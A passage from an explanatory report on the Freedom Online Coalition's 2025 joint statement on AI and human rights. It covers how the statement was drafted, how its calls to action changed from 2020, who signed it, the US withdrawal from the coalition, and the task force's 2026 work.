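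By 7 May the co-chairs had circulated a preliminary "zero draft" for comment, and members had a week left to respond. On 28 May the co-chairs were about to send a second draft so that governments could mark their red lines, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #5 2025* (2025). The launch followed on 25 June.

People outside the coalition seem to have had less opportunity to comment than in 2020, when Canada held a workshop and took comments online. Under an early plan published by the Internet Governance Forum, the task force would have used the 2025 launch session to collect feedback for the update. By late May, the co-chairs intended to publish the finished statement at the session instead. The minutes contain no mention of a public consultation on the AI statement, although the coalition was running one that spring on its principles for digital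 public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments).

### How far did the Advisory Network's role grow?

The Advisory Network only advised on the 2020 statement, but one of its members, ICNL, helped lead the 2025 update. It is hard to tell how much of the text came from ICNL or the rest of the network.

ICNL writes in *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* that it "contributed substantively" to the statement and helped build consensus among participating states. At the launch, Noorman credited the Advisory Network with strengthening the text. ICNL was describing its own work and Noorman was thanking partners, so neither account is strong evidence of who shaped the statement. According to the May minutes, the Netherlands reported on the drafting, and Estonia, the coalition's chair that year, thanked it for leading that work. These sources don't show whether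 ICNL wrote whole paragraphs or mostly edited other people's.

The network's influence probably came through the task force rather than through formal advice. Governments planned to discuss the network's 2025 advice at a joint meeting in June, and the listed subjects did not include AI.

ICNL's new position also had a clear limit. It could help to write the statement, but only governments could sign it.

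### What the new text adds

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) makes nineteen calls to action, compared with ten in the 2020 statement, and they cover a much wider range of subjects.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | States, working with companies, civil society and academics | "All governments, institutions, and technology actors" |
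| Tools of repression | Oppose and refrain from repressive use | Also refrain from developing or exporting systems that can predictably undermine human rights |
| Due diligence by companies | Encourage companies to follow voluntary guidelines | Encourage due diligence and, "where appropriate", require it |
| Deactivating systems | Keep assessing systems while they run | Developers and deployers should show that they can reverse or deactivate them |
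| Disinformation | No separate call | Adopt legal, technical and organisational safeguards |
| Language diversity | No separate call | Ensure the development of locally relevant AI models |
| Gender-based violence | No separate call | Described at length, but still no separate call |
| Environmental cost | No separate call | Promote information-sharing between the UN's AI panel and environmental bodies |
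| Reporting of misuse | No separate call | "Explore" coordinated reporting mechanisms |
| Recent international bodies and treaties | Did not yet exist | Press the UN's AI bodies to embed human rights; welcome the Council of Europe's AI convention |

The call on exports is probably the biggest advance. The 2020 statement concentrated on how states use technology such as the railway cameras in the earlier example. Suppose the cameras' supplier also wants to sell them to a foreign government that jails protesters. Under the 2025 statement, both the supplier and its home government should hold back if the buyer's misuse is predictable. But the signatories did not propose export licences or say who should judge what is predictable.

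The wording of that call is also loose. The phrase "arbitrary or unlawful" surveillance in the 2020 text became "arbitrary and unlawful" in 2025, which makes it easier for a government to argue that the call doesn't cover cameras authorized by statute. But the call includes systems with only "the potential" for such surveillance, which could mean almost any facial recognition software. The change to "and" may be a slip, because the first call in the list refers to "arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy", as the treaty does.

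In that first call, the signatories name a specific right against interference with privacy, while elsewhere they repeat the looser "privacy rights" of 2020.

### Which provisions are firm?

The 2025 statement is firmer on due diligence than before, saying that governments should require it from AI developers and deployers in cases each government considers appropriate. It also says companies should demonstrate that they can switch a system off, but doesn't specify when they should switch it off. The 2024 statement on governments' own use of AI went further by calling on governments to stop using systems whose risks remain unacceptable.

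The 2025 call on access to remedy is weaker than the 2020 wording. Under the 2020 statement, states "need to" provide an effective remedy, while the 2025 signatories call for governments and others to "explore" legal frameworks with enforceable provisions on remedies. They also call separately for clear redress procedures in high-risk settings.

The statement also uses the verb "explore" for reporting misuse, which Germany had presented as a practical project in 2023. Its support for the Council of Europe's convention, a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, is similarly mild. The signatories welcome the convention and recognise its potential, but they don't ask anyone to join it. Maria Adebahr, Germany's cyber ambassador, did ask countries to join at the launch, and pointed out that those outside Europe could too. The signatories are a little more concrete about supporting the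 UN human rights office, saying that states should consider giving it more resources to monitor AI's effects.

Some of the strongest wording has no matching call for action. The signatories describe how AI enables online harassment and the sharing of intimate images without consent, but their closest call is to protect the people most at risk, a group that includes women according to a footnote. On language, they use the firm verb "ensure" but don't say who should build the local models or pay for them.

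The 2025 statement also no longer names remote biometric identification or automated content moderation, the two technologies at the centre of the 2020 text. It covers them with broader terms such as "surveillance" and "information control". These terms suit a statement that must also address chatbots and synthetic images, but an interior ministry buying cameras would find more specific guidance in the 2020 text.

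### Why this statement has a list of signatories

The coalition issued the 2020 statement in its own name because no government objected. The 2025 statement begins "We, the undersigned members" and applies only to the members that signed it.

In May the Netherlands said it would ask governments to opt in one by one if there was no consensus. On 23 June Estonia told the Steering Committee that members had objected during the silence procedures for all recent statements, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #6 2025* (2025). The minutes don't name the objectors or give their reasons. The Netherlands expected the lack of consensus to last for the foreseeable future.

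Collecting signatures took a lot of work, so members discussed putting every government's name on a statement unless that government opted out. The Netherlands, Germany and Sweden favoured this. Switzerland thought it might be easier but warned that any statement without consensus was weaker, and Luxembourg knew of governments that disliked opting out. Ghana wanted opting out to come first and opting in later. It also suggested limiting the number of statements per quarter, saying ministries needed time to review each text.

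The distinction between a coalition statement and a signatories' statement is easy to miss because the Freedom Online Coalition labels both the 2020 and 2025 texts "FOC Joint Statement" on the task force's web page.

### Who signed, and who did not

At the launch, Noorman announced that 21 countries had endorsed the statement. The coalition then had 42 members, including the United States, so this was about half. The Support Unit later said that past practice had recommended endorsement by at least 50% of members for an opt-in text, so the statement was close to that minimum.

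On 27 March 2026 the coalition's list had 24 member governments:

- **Europe:** Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico.
- **The Caucasus:** Armenia and Georgia.

Taiwan signed as an observer. No African member signed, although the text puts much emphasis on local languages and underrepresented regions.

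Seventeen current members listed in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Freedom Online Coalition* are not on the statement's list of signatories: Argentina, Australia, Cape Verde, Ghana, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Lithuania, the Maldives, Moldova, Mongolia, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain and Tunisia. The United States, then still a member, did not sign either. Norway's absence is a little awkward because it hosted the forum where the task force launched the statement.

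Of these, only Ghana is known to have given a reason. Two days before the launch, Germany asked why some Steering Committee members had not yet signed. Finland, Ghana, Denmark and Sweden said their internal processes were still under way. Finland, Denmark and Sweden eventually signed, but Ghana had not done so by March 2026, even though Divine Selase Agbeti, the head of its Cyber Security Authority, had spoken on the launch panel. Agbeti did not criticise the text, and an unfinished review does not imply opposition.

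### Objections at the launch

The launch took place in Lillestrøm, near Oslo. Noorman drew partly on Dutch experience to argue for the statement. Biased automated systems for detecting welfare fraud had caused what Noorman called one of the country's "most painful domestic human rights failures", according to Digital Watch. The Netherlands had since introduced human rights impact assessments and a public register of more than a thousand government algorithms.

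Two people in the audience were less satisfied. One, Carlos Vera from the Internet Governance Forum's group in Ecuador, wanted people outside the coalition to be able to comment on the statement and sign it, and added that some governments didn't know the coalition existed. Noorman had already said that governments outside the coalition could endorse the text, but this did not help civil society groups. Zach Lampell of ICNL promised to raise the matter at a task force meeting the next day. The March 2026 list contains no civil society groups and no governments other than the coalition's members and observers.

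Svetlana Zenz, who works with civil society and technology companies in Asia, asked what the coalition could do to protect people beyond issuing statements. Zenz also asked Microsoft how it could reduce risks to users when it works with oppressive governments.

Noorman answered that diplomats raise internet shutdowns with the governments responsible, and that conversations behind closed doors can be more open. Adebahr agreed that quiet diplomacy sometimes works, but said governments need to be forceful at other times. Neither ambassador gave an example of diplomacy changing a government's use of AI. Erika Moret of Microsoft was more specific, saying the company runs checks before entering high-risk markets and limits its services where misuse of facial recognition is likely.

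Agbeti instead said that the coalition should first promote responsible behaviour by citizens, some of whom had used AI to spread lies about the government and to create cryptocurrency pages in the president's name. He added that citizens should be able to use AI without fear of arrest. These aims can conflict, and the statement's call for legal safeguards against disinformation has the same difficulty, since a government could use such laws against its critics. The signatories tried to prevent this by requiring safeguards to comply with human rights law.

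### The United States leaves the coalition

The United States attended the Steering Committee meeting on 4 December 2025 at which members discussed renewing the task force. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the country to leave the coalition. His memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directs government agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies "as soon as possible" and lists the Freedom Online Coalition among those outside the UN.

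The memorandum gives no reason specific to the coalition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says only that the listed bodies "operate contrary to U.S. national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty". The withdrawal became formal on February 10, when the United States notified Switzerland, the new chair, by letter. The coalition expressed regret and said it remained open to working with the United States again.

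The 2025 statement lost no signatory, and the United States was not one of the task force's leaders. But the task force can no longer rely on the government with the most direct authority over many of the largest AI companies, just as its statement has begun to address companies directly. The United States had also drafted the 2024 statement on governments' own use of AI, which neither the memorandum nor the coalition's notice mentions.

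Funding was already a concern. In June 2025 Luxembourg recalled that the United States had contributed generously and suggested asking other countries to help pay for the Support Unit and civil society work. Germany relieved some of the pressure by doubling its funding for the coalition from the previous year, which Adebahr announced at the launch.

The departure may remove one possible objector, but it won't necessarily restore consensus. In January 2026 Armenia said it could not take part in statements about particular countries, so a statement on internet shutdowns in Iran also had to go out in the names of its signatories.

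### The task force in 2026

The Steering Committee renewed the task force's mandate by silence procedure in December 2025, with the same three leaders, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #1 2026* (2026). On 5 February the group held its learning call on technical standards, with speakers from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. One conclusion was that standards offer useful guidance but cannot replace binding law. The group's session in New Delhi two weeks later covered how people could have AI-driven decisions in public services reviewed.

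The year's largest event on the task force's subject was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy.

In February, Switzerland proposed that governments and the Advisory Network write a joint statement for the occasion. Members liked the idea but raised practical questions, including how to respect the neutrality of the Dialogue's co-chairs. The coalition released a statement in July. Media Rights Agenda reports that members of the Advisory Network's new and previous cohorts endorsed it, but does not say which governments did. In 2025, by contrast, the network could help with the text but not endorse it.

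Much of the content also appeared in the 2025 statement. The additions cover child sexual exploitation, harms to workers, and support for the African Union's AI strategy. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* also reports that the coalition asked the Dialogue to connect existing UN processes instead of creating parallel ones. Neither account mentions the task force, so its role in the drafting is unclear.

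Lampell, who had presented the 2025 statement as a co-chair, spoke at the Dialogue on behalf of ICNL. Lampell (2026), in *Human Rights and AI Governance*, asked governments for three things:

- bans or moratoria on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights;
- a certification system for AI, linked to the rules on what governments may buy;
- a right to contest and correct harmful decisions made with AI, with an accountable person or organisation in the process.

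The first two go well beyond the 2025 statement, which bans no category of AI and proposes no certification. Lampell said ICNL would keep working on rules for AI through the task force, among other bodies.
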